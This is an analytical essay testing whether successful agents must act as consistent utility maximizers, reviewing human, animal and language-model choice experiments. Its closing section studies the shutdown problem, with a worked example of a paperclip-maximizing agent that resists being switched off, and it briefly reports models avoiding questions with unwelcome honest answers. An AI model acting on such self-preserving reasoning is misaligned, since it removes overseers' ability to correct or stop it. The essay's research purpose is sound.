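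This is a good reply to the claim that training must produce a system that maximizes the value of outcomes. But a system that earned as much reward as possible under this training would still be maximizing a score that covers risks as well as results. An observer could learn about the system's behaviour from this score only if they already knew which duties counted and which risks were too great.

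### Trades that never come and sums that take too long

A money pump works only if a trader knows the agent's preferences and controls the order of the offers, and the agent keeps agreeing to pay. Someone who buys headphones every few years, from a shop that displays every pair, is unlikely to meet such a trader. She can also protect herself without making her preferences consistent, for example by refusing to deal with anyone who has already sold her the same thing twice.

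Some losses are also too small to be worth preventing, as the Arbital entry acknowledges. A firm that wastes $0.10 on one in every hundred of its 5,000 yearly purchases loses $5 a year, less than it would pay an employee to find the problem.

Sometimes consistency requires too much computation. Levine calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, since an exact maximizer must compare an exponentially growing number of possible futures. In 2022 the economist Modibo Camara studied consistent agents with limited computing power, ruling out only behaviour that computer scientists believe is fundamentally hard to compute. He showed that if such an agent's choices obey the expected utility axioms, they look like *choice bracketing*, which means splitting a large decision into parts and deciding each part separately.

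A shopkeeper deciding which of 50 products to stock has 2^50 possible selections, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer checking a million a second would need about 36 years to check them all. If the profit from each product doesn't depend on the others, she can decide on one product at a time and still find the best selection. But if products compete for the same customers, deciding on each separately can lead to a much worse selection, and for some patterns of competition nobody knows a method that always finds the best one quickly.

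She could stay consistent by ignoring the competition between products, or allow for it with heuristics that sometimes break the axioms. Camara proved that an agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off using heuristics that look irrational to an observer. This directly challenges step 3, because the more successful agent may be the one that fits no expected utility function.

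### A pressure of unknown strength

Most of these objections are compatible with Grace's view that coherence arguments describe a pressure toward coherence, which other incentives can outweigh. This pressure can act through the agent's own corrections, through its makers or the process that selects it, or through competition from more consistent rivals. A heuristic agent that can't examine its own rules can change only through its makers or through selection.

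Grace expects corrections to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. If it is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of colours. She also expects corrections to make agents more effective, because inconsistency wastes effort. A company that kept rotating among three chief executives with different priorities would spend much of its time undoing its own work.

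Nobody knows how strong this pressure toward consistency is. Grace points out that it hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, since they still violate the independence axiom in certain well-known choices between gambles. She doesn't treat this as strong evidence about AI, because machines have quickly done things that took evolution that long, and because how hard it is to correct an inconsistency depends on the agent's design.

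Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, suggests using several models of advanced AI instead of relying on one. He adds that working out what goals a system is likely to have, if any, is sometimes more important than formally modeling how it makes decisions. Grace's view implies something researchers could test, which is that heuristic agents that trade often against skilled opponents, and whose rules are easy to correct, should be more consistent than those that rarely trade or can't easily change.

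## Whether successful people and animals choose more consistently

If success required an agent to behave as a maximizer, successful people should choose more consistently than unsuccessful people. Researchers have tested this by comparing the consistency of people's choices with their wealth or winnings. A few have also taken money from inconsistent people to see whether they become more consistent.

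### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 25 budget choices to 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each choice, a participant divided points between two accounts, x and y, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to do so. For example, she might be able to choose 100 points in x, 50 in y, or any mixture on the line between. An equal split would give her about 33 points in each account, while putting everything in x would give her an even chance of 100 points or nothing. The rate of exchange between the accounts changed at random between choices. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in the account that paid out.

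The average score on Afriat's efficiency index was 0.881, so a typical participant's choices fit some utility function if we allow for her wasting about 12% of each budget. High-income people scored 3.3 percentage points higher than low-income people, and the more educated scored 2.6 points higher than the less educated. Older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones but have had longer to save, so any comparison with wealth has to allow for age.

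The main comparison covers 517 households in which the person who manages the finances took part and was at least 35. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more household wealth. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average participant and a perfectly consistent one. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers also controlled for income in earlier years, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan. It fell somewhat when they added a three-question test of whether people check their first intuition. Each extra correct answer on that test was associated with about 12% more wealth.

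An 18% difference is large for a score from a short online task, but small compared with the differences between households. A household at the 75th percentile of wealth had €242,100, about 22 times as much as one at the 25th percentile. The main estimate uses the logarithm of wealth, so it leaves out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets, which are the least successful by this measure. When Choi and colleagues used wealth in euros instead, the association was still large but less certain.

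The correlation does not show what causes what. Choi and colleagues think the score captures a general ability to make decisions, which helps people accumulate wealth. They point out that a score one standard deviation higher went with a 4.7-point higher chance of owning a home, which Dutch tax rules favour. But people who already have savings may get practice at dividing money between risky assets, which the task resembles. Some unmeasured trait, such as attention to detail, could also produce both the wealth and the score. The controls make some of these explanations less likely, but only an experiment that changed people's consistency or their wealth could settle the question.

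A high score does not imply that someone chooses well, either. A participant who always put everything in account x would score a perfect 1, because her choices fit a utility function that counts only points in x. When x could hold at most 50 points and y could hold 100, she would be choosing an even chance of €12.50 over an even chance of €25. Twenty-nine participants did something close to this. Always splitting the points equally also earns a perfect score, and Choi and colleagues note that people may be consistent because they use a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem. So even if consistency helps people get rich, some consistent people may be heuristic agents.

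### Inconsistent people who earned more

In *Inconsistency Pays?*, Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) report the opposite pattern among 881 participants in Canada. Each participant made 40 choices between a smaller sum and a larger, later one, and 32 choices involving risk. The researchers classed participants as time-inconsistent if the compensation they required for waiting a month, or a year, depended on when the wait began. By this test, 758 people were time-inconsistent, and 553 made risky choices that were inconsistent with expected utility.

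They then added up the value of each person's 72 choices, discounting delayed payments at a 5% interest rate and valuing gambles at their average payoff. Time-inconsistent people had totals $213 higher on average than consistent people, and people who violated expected utility theory had totals $112 higher than those who didn't. These differences are large, since the highest and lowest totals were only $1,159 apart. After the researchers controlled for risk-taking and personal characteristics such as household income, the first difference barely changed and the second shrank by about half.

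The explanation is that most of the consistent people were consistently impatient or consistently cautious. Suppose someone makes five choices between $65 now and a larger sum in a year: $68.25, $78, $97.50, $130 or $195. She then makes the same five choices with both dates a year later. At 5% interest, the totals are:

| How she chooses | Value of the ten choices |
|---|---|
| Never waits | $635 |
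| Takes the money now, but waits when both dates are a year later | $841 |
| Always waits | $1,058 |

The inconsistent person earns more than the consistently impatient one and less than the consistently patient one. In the real data, among people who gave the same answers in two such sets of choices, 36% refused every offer to wait and 23% accepted every one. The result shows that consistency alone is a poor guide to earnings, because no consistency rule specifies how patient to be. It doesn't show that inconsistency makes money, because the highest possible total would go to someone who always waited and always took the gamble with the higher average payoff, and she would be perfectly consistent. An impatient person may be doing well by her own standard if she would rather have the money now.

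Berg and colleagues also invited 156 people back after six months to make the same 72 choices. They report that the median person changed 57.5 answers and that people who changed about that many had the highest totals. That figure looks doubtful, because nearly all the choices had two options, and someone who tossed a coin each time would change only about half of their answers. It may instead be the number of answers that stayed the same, in which case the people with the highest totals repeated most of their answers.

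### Searching for losses

Neither study observed anyone losing money because a trader exploited her inconsistency. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the research literature for documented losses of any kind:

| Kind of inconsistency | Articles found | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that form a cycle | 107 | No case of anyone being exploited repeatedly |
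| Preferences that depend on the method of asking | 1,036 | Four studies that tested for a cost |
| Preferences that change when an option is added | 200 | None |

They also looked through several hundred references on choices that depend on wording, and found only a few negotiation exercises with indirect signs that such choices left people worse off. When they asked about 1,000 decision researchers on a mailing list for examples, they received ten suggestions and thought one of them deserved a closer look.

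Arkes and colleagues searched broadly, but they judged most articles by title and abstract and would have missed a loss reported under other terms. Their search terms did not cover research on budget choices, and they don't discuss the association with wealth that Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) had reported the year before in *Who Is (More) Rational?* The bigger problem is that hardly anyone had tested for losses. If only four of the 1,036 articles did, the other 1,032 provide no evidence either way. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for losses is not evidence that there are none.

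The four studies that did test whether inconsistency has a cost looked at *preference reversals*. One bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4, and another gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Suppose someone prices the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second for $5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and then buy the first back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

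When experimenters did this to people, most of them soon stopped reversing their preferences. In a 2003 experiment, the rate of reversals began at 33%, halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after the ninth. In one group in a 1990 experiment, reversals dropped from 55 to 1 after three transactions. A 1985 experiment reduced the average cost of reversals by 39% but did not make them rarer.

Arkes and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence against the idea that inconsistency is costly, since people learn to avoid the losses. But the experiments are the best direct evidence for the pressure towards coherence that Grace describes, because people became more consistent after a trader took their money. The pressure seems weaker without such a trader. In a 2010 experiment with real payments but no trader exploiting inconsistent choices, preference reversals were as common after six rounds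 as at the start. In a 2009 experiment, market experience removed the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common.

### Experience in real markets

*Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2003) studied the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value something more once they own it, outside the laboratory. If an experimenter gives mugs to a random half of a group and pens of similar value to the other half, about half of the people should prefer the item they didn't get. When the endowment effect is strong, far fewer want to swap. A person who would keep whichever item she received has no fixed ranking of the two, like the woman who could not compare a piano with a holiday.

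In the two markets List studied, people with more trading experience behaved more as standard theory predicts. This could have happened because people without the endowment effect trade more, so List ran an experiment to separate that explanation from learning. He found that experience itself played a significant role in removing the effect. His evidence about the direction of cause is therefore stronger than the Dutch correlation, though it concerns only one inconsistency and not people's choices in general.

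List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, also find considerable evidence that markets make people more rational. But as Berg and colleagues point out, List and Millimet did not show that inconsistent traders did worse. People may become consistent because inconsistency loses them money, or just because they get used to the goods and the prices.

Training in consistency does not necessarily make people's beliefs more accurate. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's probability estimates agreed with one another and with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. A person with consistent but inaccurate beliefs could choose very consistently and still make bad decisions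 about their health.

### Bees, ants and ant colonies

Animals that forage successfully can also choose inconsistently. Sharoni Shafir reported in 1994 that honeybees sometimes choose in cycles among artificial flowers. This can happen if a bee compares flowers with each other instead of valuing each one separately, like the shopper who compared headphones by their differences in price and quality. Arkes and colleagues cite a 2011 study of an amoeba-like organism whose choices between two options depended on what else was available. Inconsistent choices can also be the best ones for survival, as they were for the bird that had ten minutes left before dark.

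Other animals reason consistently where mistakes are dangerous. Males of one fish species watch their rivals fight in pairs and work out who ranks above whom, even for pairs they have not seen fight. A fish that could not do this might attack a much stronger male. Arkes and colleagues argue that this ability evolved for a particular task and doesn't make the fish consistent about everything.

An ant colony can choose consistently even when its members do not. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported an experiment in which ants chose between two nest sites, each better than the other in one respect. When the researchers added a third site that was clearly worse than one of the first two, lone ants changed their preference between those two, but whole colonies did not.

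A simple model shows how a colony can choose more consistently than a lone ant. Suppose that 60 scouts spread out evenly among the sites, that each visits only one, and that the colony moves to whichever site the most scouts recruit for. Half of the scouts that visit site A recruit for it, and 60% of those that visit site B recruit for B. With only A and B available, 15 scouts recruit for A and 18 for B. Now add site C, which resembles A but is worse, and for which 20% of visitors recruit. Then 10 scouts recruit for A, 12 for B and 4 for C, so the colony still moves to B. A lone ant that visits all three sites might choose A because it looks good beside C. In the colony, no ant makes that comparison, so adding C can't change the support for A relative to B.

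Conversely, a group can choose inconsistently even when each member is consistent. Suppose three friends rank three restaurants in the three ways that the professor ranked her meeting places. Each friend is consistent, but when they vote on two restaurants at a time, the majority choices form a cycle.

Testing step 3 therefore requires observing the choices of the agent whose success is in question. Whether its parts choose consistently doesn't show whether the whole does. For ants, the colony is the natural unit to test, since an ant rarely has to find a nest alone and all the ants depend on the site the colony picks. The experiment fits the idea that selection favours consistency where it matters for survival, but it tested only the effect of adding a poor option and doesn't rule out cycles in colonies' choices.

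### How consistent successful people are

Success doesn't seem to require near-perfect consistency. The average Dutch participant scored 0.881, and high earners scored only 0.033 more than low earners, so high earners must have wasted roughly a tenth of each budget on average. In an earlier experiment with twice as many choices, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, and about a third of them scored 0.95 or less.

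Consistency in one task is also weak evidence of consistency in another. Of the Dutch participants, 624 had also taken part in a different experiment on risk, where researchers estimated how often each person chose at random instead of by preference. Choi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between the two measures of consistency. Successful people come fairly close to maximizing some utility function when they divide a known budget, and closer still when they trade repeatedly and lose money on each mistake. There is little evidence that they are more consistent than anyone else in choices that are rare, unfamiliar or spread over many years.

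## How consistent the choices of language models are

Experimenters can ask a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, the same question 20 times without its earlier answers affecting the later ones, whereas a person would remember what she had said. Language models are also a good test of whether success brings consistency, because they succeed at many tasks, such as writing software and answering medical questions, and nobody wrote a utility function into them.

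Developers train language models with numerical rewards. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they favour, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores work as a utility function for grading text, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Utility Engineering* against confusing them with the model's own values. A model may just have picked up habits that scored well in training, which would make it more like a heuristic agent. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether its choices fit a utility function. In these experiments, a preference is only a tendency to choose one thing over another, whatever the model does or doesn't feel.

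### Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

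They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of ½. The model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it chose the first over the third only 60% of the time, the function would not fit. The list contains 124,750 possible pairs, and the function has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, so this fixed-outcome representation could easily have failed.

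It fit larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in 25%. This is good evidence that large models rank a fixed list of outcomes fairly consistently. It doesn't show that they compute utilities, since someone working through a checklist would rank outcomes just as consistently.

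Budget choices give a similar result. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) cites an experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on Afriat's efficiency index, higher than people in comparable experiments. But the model divided money between only two goods at a limited number of prices, and an agent that always spends half on each would score a perfect 1. Andrews also reports that Wen (2025) found much less consistency when the prompt gave the model a role such as economist or biotechnology expert.

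Expected utility theory requires more of a model's choices than a ranking does, and the evidence that models satisfy its axioms is mixed. According to Andrews, the larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study mostly satisfied them, but Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations, which became less common when models reasoned at greater length.

### Answers that depend on the order of the options

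Averaging over both orders of the options hides inconsistency caused by the order. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effect of order separately. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a score. If we consider only the two permitted answers, with scores a and b, then at the standard setting

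P(A) = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b).

Within one question, these scores work as utilities whatever the model answers, so representing its choices this way is trivial. Testing consistency requires checking whether the scores from different questions agree. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly for seven models and estimated choice probabilities for the other five, mostly from repeated answers.

Suppose a model scores "A" 3 points higher than "B" when the safe portfolio is listed first, and 1 point higher when the risky portfolio is listed first. Half the difference between these gaps, 1 point, measures how much the model favours the safe portfolio. The other 2 points in the first gap come from favouring whichever portfolio is listed first. The model therefore usually picks the first option in either order, even though it favours the safe portfolio.

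After removing the effect of order, Buchanan and Foster found that every model always favoured the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk. When a model favoured one portfolio over a second and the second over a third, it usually favoured the first over the third. Eleven models did so at least 95% of the time, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, did so 86% of the time.

A simple utility function described their choices fairly well:

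utility = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. The estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Given a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, the fitted functions favour the riskier portfolio for Qwen (8.9 against 5.6) and the safer one for Ministral (4.5 against 0.5).

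The models did much worse on two other tests. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one of the letters. When the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two, the odds of choosing one of those two over the other changed. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

This index can be misleading because some models have much stronger preferences than others. Gemma 4's score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and Llama's to a factor of about 1.2. But one extra percentage point of return multiplies the odds by about 4.4 for Gemma 4 and only 1.04 for Llama. The irrelevant portfolio therefore affects Gemma 4's choices roughly as much as 2 percentage points of return would, and Llama's roughly as much as 4 would, so its influence relative to that of return is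 greater for Llama.

A model whose answers depend on the order of the options may still rank the outcomes consistently, so order dependence is a different fault from inconsistent ranking. Both faults matter to step 3 because the options in a real choice always come in some order. If two options are close in utility, an observer who knows the model's fitted utilities but not the order can't reliably predict its choice.

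### What happens when an outcome improves

Even a good ranking of 500 outcomes may be of little use for predicting choices about outcomes that are not on the list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, varying one property from least to most desirable. For example, a generator might range from poor to excellent. They asked models to choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, presenting each pair 20 times and reversing the order for half of them. A model that chooses an ordinary generator over a holiday should choose an excellent one over the same holiday at least as often.

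The researchers kept 100 sets of versions whose order passed several checks by another model, GPT-5.5. When the tested models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the versions with other outcomes, their choices often didn't follow that order. Across 16 model configurations, the chance of choosing the outcome rose or stayed the same with each improvement across the seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning (writing out its thinking before answering).

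The same choices were still fairly predictable. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. When one answer favoured the improved outcome and another didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the versions, the figure dropped to 66.4%.

These results are compatible because the 59.5% comes from a strict test, in which a drop from 18 choices in 20 to 17 at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If drops were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a drop at about one step in twelve. Many drops may be too small to change which outcome the model usually chooses. But a model that ignored every improvement would pass every time. Opus 4.6's choices hardly changed on average as outcomes improved, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity.

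Consistency also seemed to vary by subject, with low scores on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in the text they learn from. That is plausible, but only one set of versions concerned religion and only three sets concerned personal freedom.

The fitted utilities seem to predict choices roughly. They usually predict which way choices will change, but they are unreliable about small differences.

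### Choosing a task and then doing it

In these experiments, nothing happens to a model as a result of its answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. They contrast this with an experiment by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), which they class as a study of stated preferences. In that experiment, a model tried to earn points in a game but faced a penalty, such as being shut down, for earning the maximum.

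In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than for creative tasks of similar length, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. This is some evidence against treating the training reward as the model's utility function because, as Wang and colleagues point out, training often rewards models for tedious work.

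In another experiment, each model made 900 choices about which of two questions to answer. Nearly every model's favourites were questions the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. Models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

More capable models chose in cycles less often. The correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, weakening to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly favoured the option in one position. In a third experiment, on work tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation without such models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. They prefer to keep these models in, because a cycle is inconsistent whether or not it comes from the order of the options. But some weaker models may cycle more because they handle the labels "A" and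 "B" poorly, rather than because they rank tasks less consistently.

Other studies they cite compare what models say with what they do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed almost perfectly about values but often acted inconsistently with the values they reported. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. An agent that maximized its stated utilities would presumably have worked harder for an outcome it ranked highly, so this result is evidence against using those utilities to predict behaviour in general.

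### Stated probabilities and medical decisions

A maximizer's decisions must also match its beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

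The test doesn't assume any particular utility function and allows for some randomness in the decisions. But it requires that utility depend only on the decision and on whether the patient has the condition. If utility could also depend on the patient's description, any pattern of decisions could be represented as maximizing some utility function.

If the model's stated probabilities contain everything it uses to judge who is ill, its decisions should give no further information about who is ill. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, then diagnoses the condition in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. If 20 of the 40 have the condition but only 10 of the 60 do, its decisions must reflect information missing from its stated probabilities.

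All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. Adding the decisions to the stated probabilities improved predictions of who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5% to 6% for the other models. Decisions clearly shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly violated this pattern in one.

The stronger models therefore come close to acting on their stated probabilities, and can do so even when those probabilities contradict one another. The probability a model assigns to a patient being ill should equal the average of the probabilities it would assign after learning the answer to one more question, weighted by how probable it rates each answer. The models usually deviated from this rule more than a statistical program trained on the real frequencies did.

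### Estimating what someone else wants

Developers also use language models to work out what a person wants, which takes a different ability from choosing consistently. A model could have perfectly consistent preferences of its own and still guess someone else's badly.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels. They asked the models how much the person would pay at most for one option, and how much the price of one option would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

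Suppose one flight costs $220 and another costs $360. A model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $300 for the first and $420 for the second. The first flight leaves her $80 better off and the second only $60, so the second would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model also estimates that the second could cost $30 more and still be equally attractive, its answers differ by $50 and favour different flights. People show the same kind of inconsistency when they reverse their preferences between bets.

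Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to separate persistent disagreement from random variation. For five models, they could rule out a single utility function in all nine sets of questions. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, they could rule one out in only four sets, although its average errors on hotels were the largest. Its answers may have varied more, which would make persistent disagreement harder to detect.

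Even the best-fitting utility functions were typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking clearly favoured different options. Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, so nobody knows whether the people described would have been more consistent. A program that always picks the flight with the highest value estimated this way may still not behave as a maximizer of any one utility function.

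### Does consistency rise with capability?

The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Source | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles among stated preferences | Mazeika and colleagues | Fewer in larger models |
| Cycles in choosing questions to answer | Wang and colleagues | Fewer in more capable models |
| Cycles in choosing work tasks | Wang and colleagues | No clear relation without models that strongly favour one position |
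| Choosing an outcome at least as often when it improves | Ajayi and colleagues | No steady rise with size |
| Ignoring a clearly worse third option | Buchanan and Foster | Larger Llama and Qwen models score lower, partly because their preferences are stronger |
| Deciding in line with stated probabilities | Yamin and colleagues | Closer match in the strongest models |

Ajayi and colleagues' results for the GPT-5.4 family separate size from reasoning. The figures are the percentages of cases in which the chance of choosing an outcome never fell as it improved:

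| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every version, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Reasoning also helped two of the other three models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The researchers suspect that smaller models may gain consistency from being trained on the outputs of larger ones, which would make the effect of size hard to isolate.

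More capable models therefore seem better at ranking a given set of options without cycles. There is less evidence that their choices follow one utility function when the options change. Newer models have since surpassed all the models tested in these studies, so the reported levels of consistency may be out of date.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could also train models for consistency directly. Andrews proposes giving a model artificial choices, such as budgets to divide at various prices, and penalizing it for inconsistency. One possible penalty is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index. Nobody has to say which choices are right, because the test compares the model's choices only with one another. Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have a terrible utility function.

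Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a particular utility function. They made one version nearly neutral towards risk, with a target β of 0.0001, and another more averse to it, with a target of 0.0045. On portfolio choices not used in training, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. By the rough conversion used earlier, adding a clearly worse third option affected one version's choices as much as 0.1 points of return and the other's as much as 0.6, down from 4 in the original model. A utility function can therefore predict a language model's choices very accurately, at least for portfolios, if the model is trained to follow it.

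If developers trained models this way, the models' consistency would no longer be good evidence that success requires consistency. A successful model might choose consistently only because its developers had penalized inconsistency. The penalty would still fit Grace's account of pressure towards coherence, particularly if developers added it because inconsistent models were less useful. To test step 3, researchers would need to study models trained only to succeed at tasks, or choices unlike those the penalty covered.

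Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast events, rewarding it according to what happened. Its probabilities became harder for a trader to exploit, although the training did not target consistency. This supports the idea that success leads to consistency, but only for beliefs. True probabilities never contradict one another, so forecasts that move towards the truth tend to become more consistent. Preferences have no such common target unless the task supplies one, such as the score in a game.

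## Which problems of ideal maximizers also arise for heuristic agents

Step 4 of the argument under test is that the problems posed for ideal maximizers also apply to any successful agent that behaves like one. Success at forecasting seems to shape an agent's beliefs more than its preferences. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for agents that succeed at many different goals.

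### What success at many goals requires

A warehouse robot receives a goal, observes the state of the warehouse, and acts. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a shelf and then lifting a box, or a choice between such sequences. The warehouse has finitely many states, the robot can get from any of them to any other, and the chance that an action has a given result never changes. Richens and colleagues assume only that the robot is competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They don't require its preferences to obey any axioms.

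An observer can then work out from the robot's choices the probability P that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a door opens on 80% of attempts, and the robot achieves goals with up to 201 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible robot would. An observer can then estimate the door's chance of opening from the robot's choices to within 5.7 percentage points. If the robot does as well on goals with up to 801 sub-goals, the error is at most 2.8 points.

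The method uses either-or goals. In a simplified version, the observer tells the robot to make the door open either at least k times in 100 attempts or fewer than k times, and each option requires a different first move. A perfect robot chooses "at least k" when k is 80 or less and "fewer than k" when k is 81 or more, so the value of k at which it switches shows how often the door opens. Richens and colleagues also prove that when goals concern only the next step, an agent can be perfect at them without its choices putting any limits on these probabilities.

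In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. The theorem is a strong reply to Brooks for agents that achieve long sequences of goals, but it doesn't show that they plan. A robot that follows a huge list of rules contains a model in this sense if we can infer the probabilities from its choices, even if it never consults one.

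The theorem yields a model and not a utility function because the observer supplies the goals. An observer who knows an agent's goal and how its world works can calculate what it should do. One who knows how its world works and what it does can try to infer its goal. Richens and colleagues cover the third case, in which the observer knows the goals and the choices and infers how the world works. As Levine points out, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone. The same robot would fetch boxes or hide them, depending on its instructions. We can therefore infer from its success that it knows a lot about warehouses, possibly including its own off switch, but not what it would do with that knowledge without instructions.

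### Resisting correction

The best-known problem for ideal maximizers is that they may not let anyone correct them. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues defined a *corrigible* agent as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. They proved that agents representable as expected utility maximizers often have an incentive either to stop people from pressing a shutdown button or to get them to press it.

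Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives an example with an agent that wants only paperclips:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

The agent gives up one paperclip by resisting but becomes much more likely to live longer, so an agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists.

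A trivial representation can't make an agent resist being switched off, because every agent has one, including a robot vacuum cleaner that lets its owner switch it off. Even a fixed-outcome representation such as "it maximizes clean floor" is not enough. The robot may fit that description in every room its owner has tried, but it has no rule relating being switched off to how clean the floor gets, so it wouldn't dodge the owner's hand.

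Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, identifies conditions weaker than expected utility maximization under which the problem does arise. The agent must look at least one step ahead. Its preferences must be transitive and must not depend on what else is available, and it must prefer a higher chance of whatever it likes better. It must also not care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, apart from the effects of doing so. Under these conditions and a further technical one, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will try to keep people from pressing it.

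An agent that can compare all its options will find it hard to avoid preferences between shorter and longer lives. Suppose a research agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short life or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a life of a given length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, because each short life can tie with at most one long life.

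Thornley finds it hard to see how an agent that doesn't look even one step ahead could be useful. This is too strong for narrow jobs, since vacuum cleaners and thermostats are useful without looking ahead. It is more plausible for the powerful agents he has in mind, which must pursue goals in the wider world.

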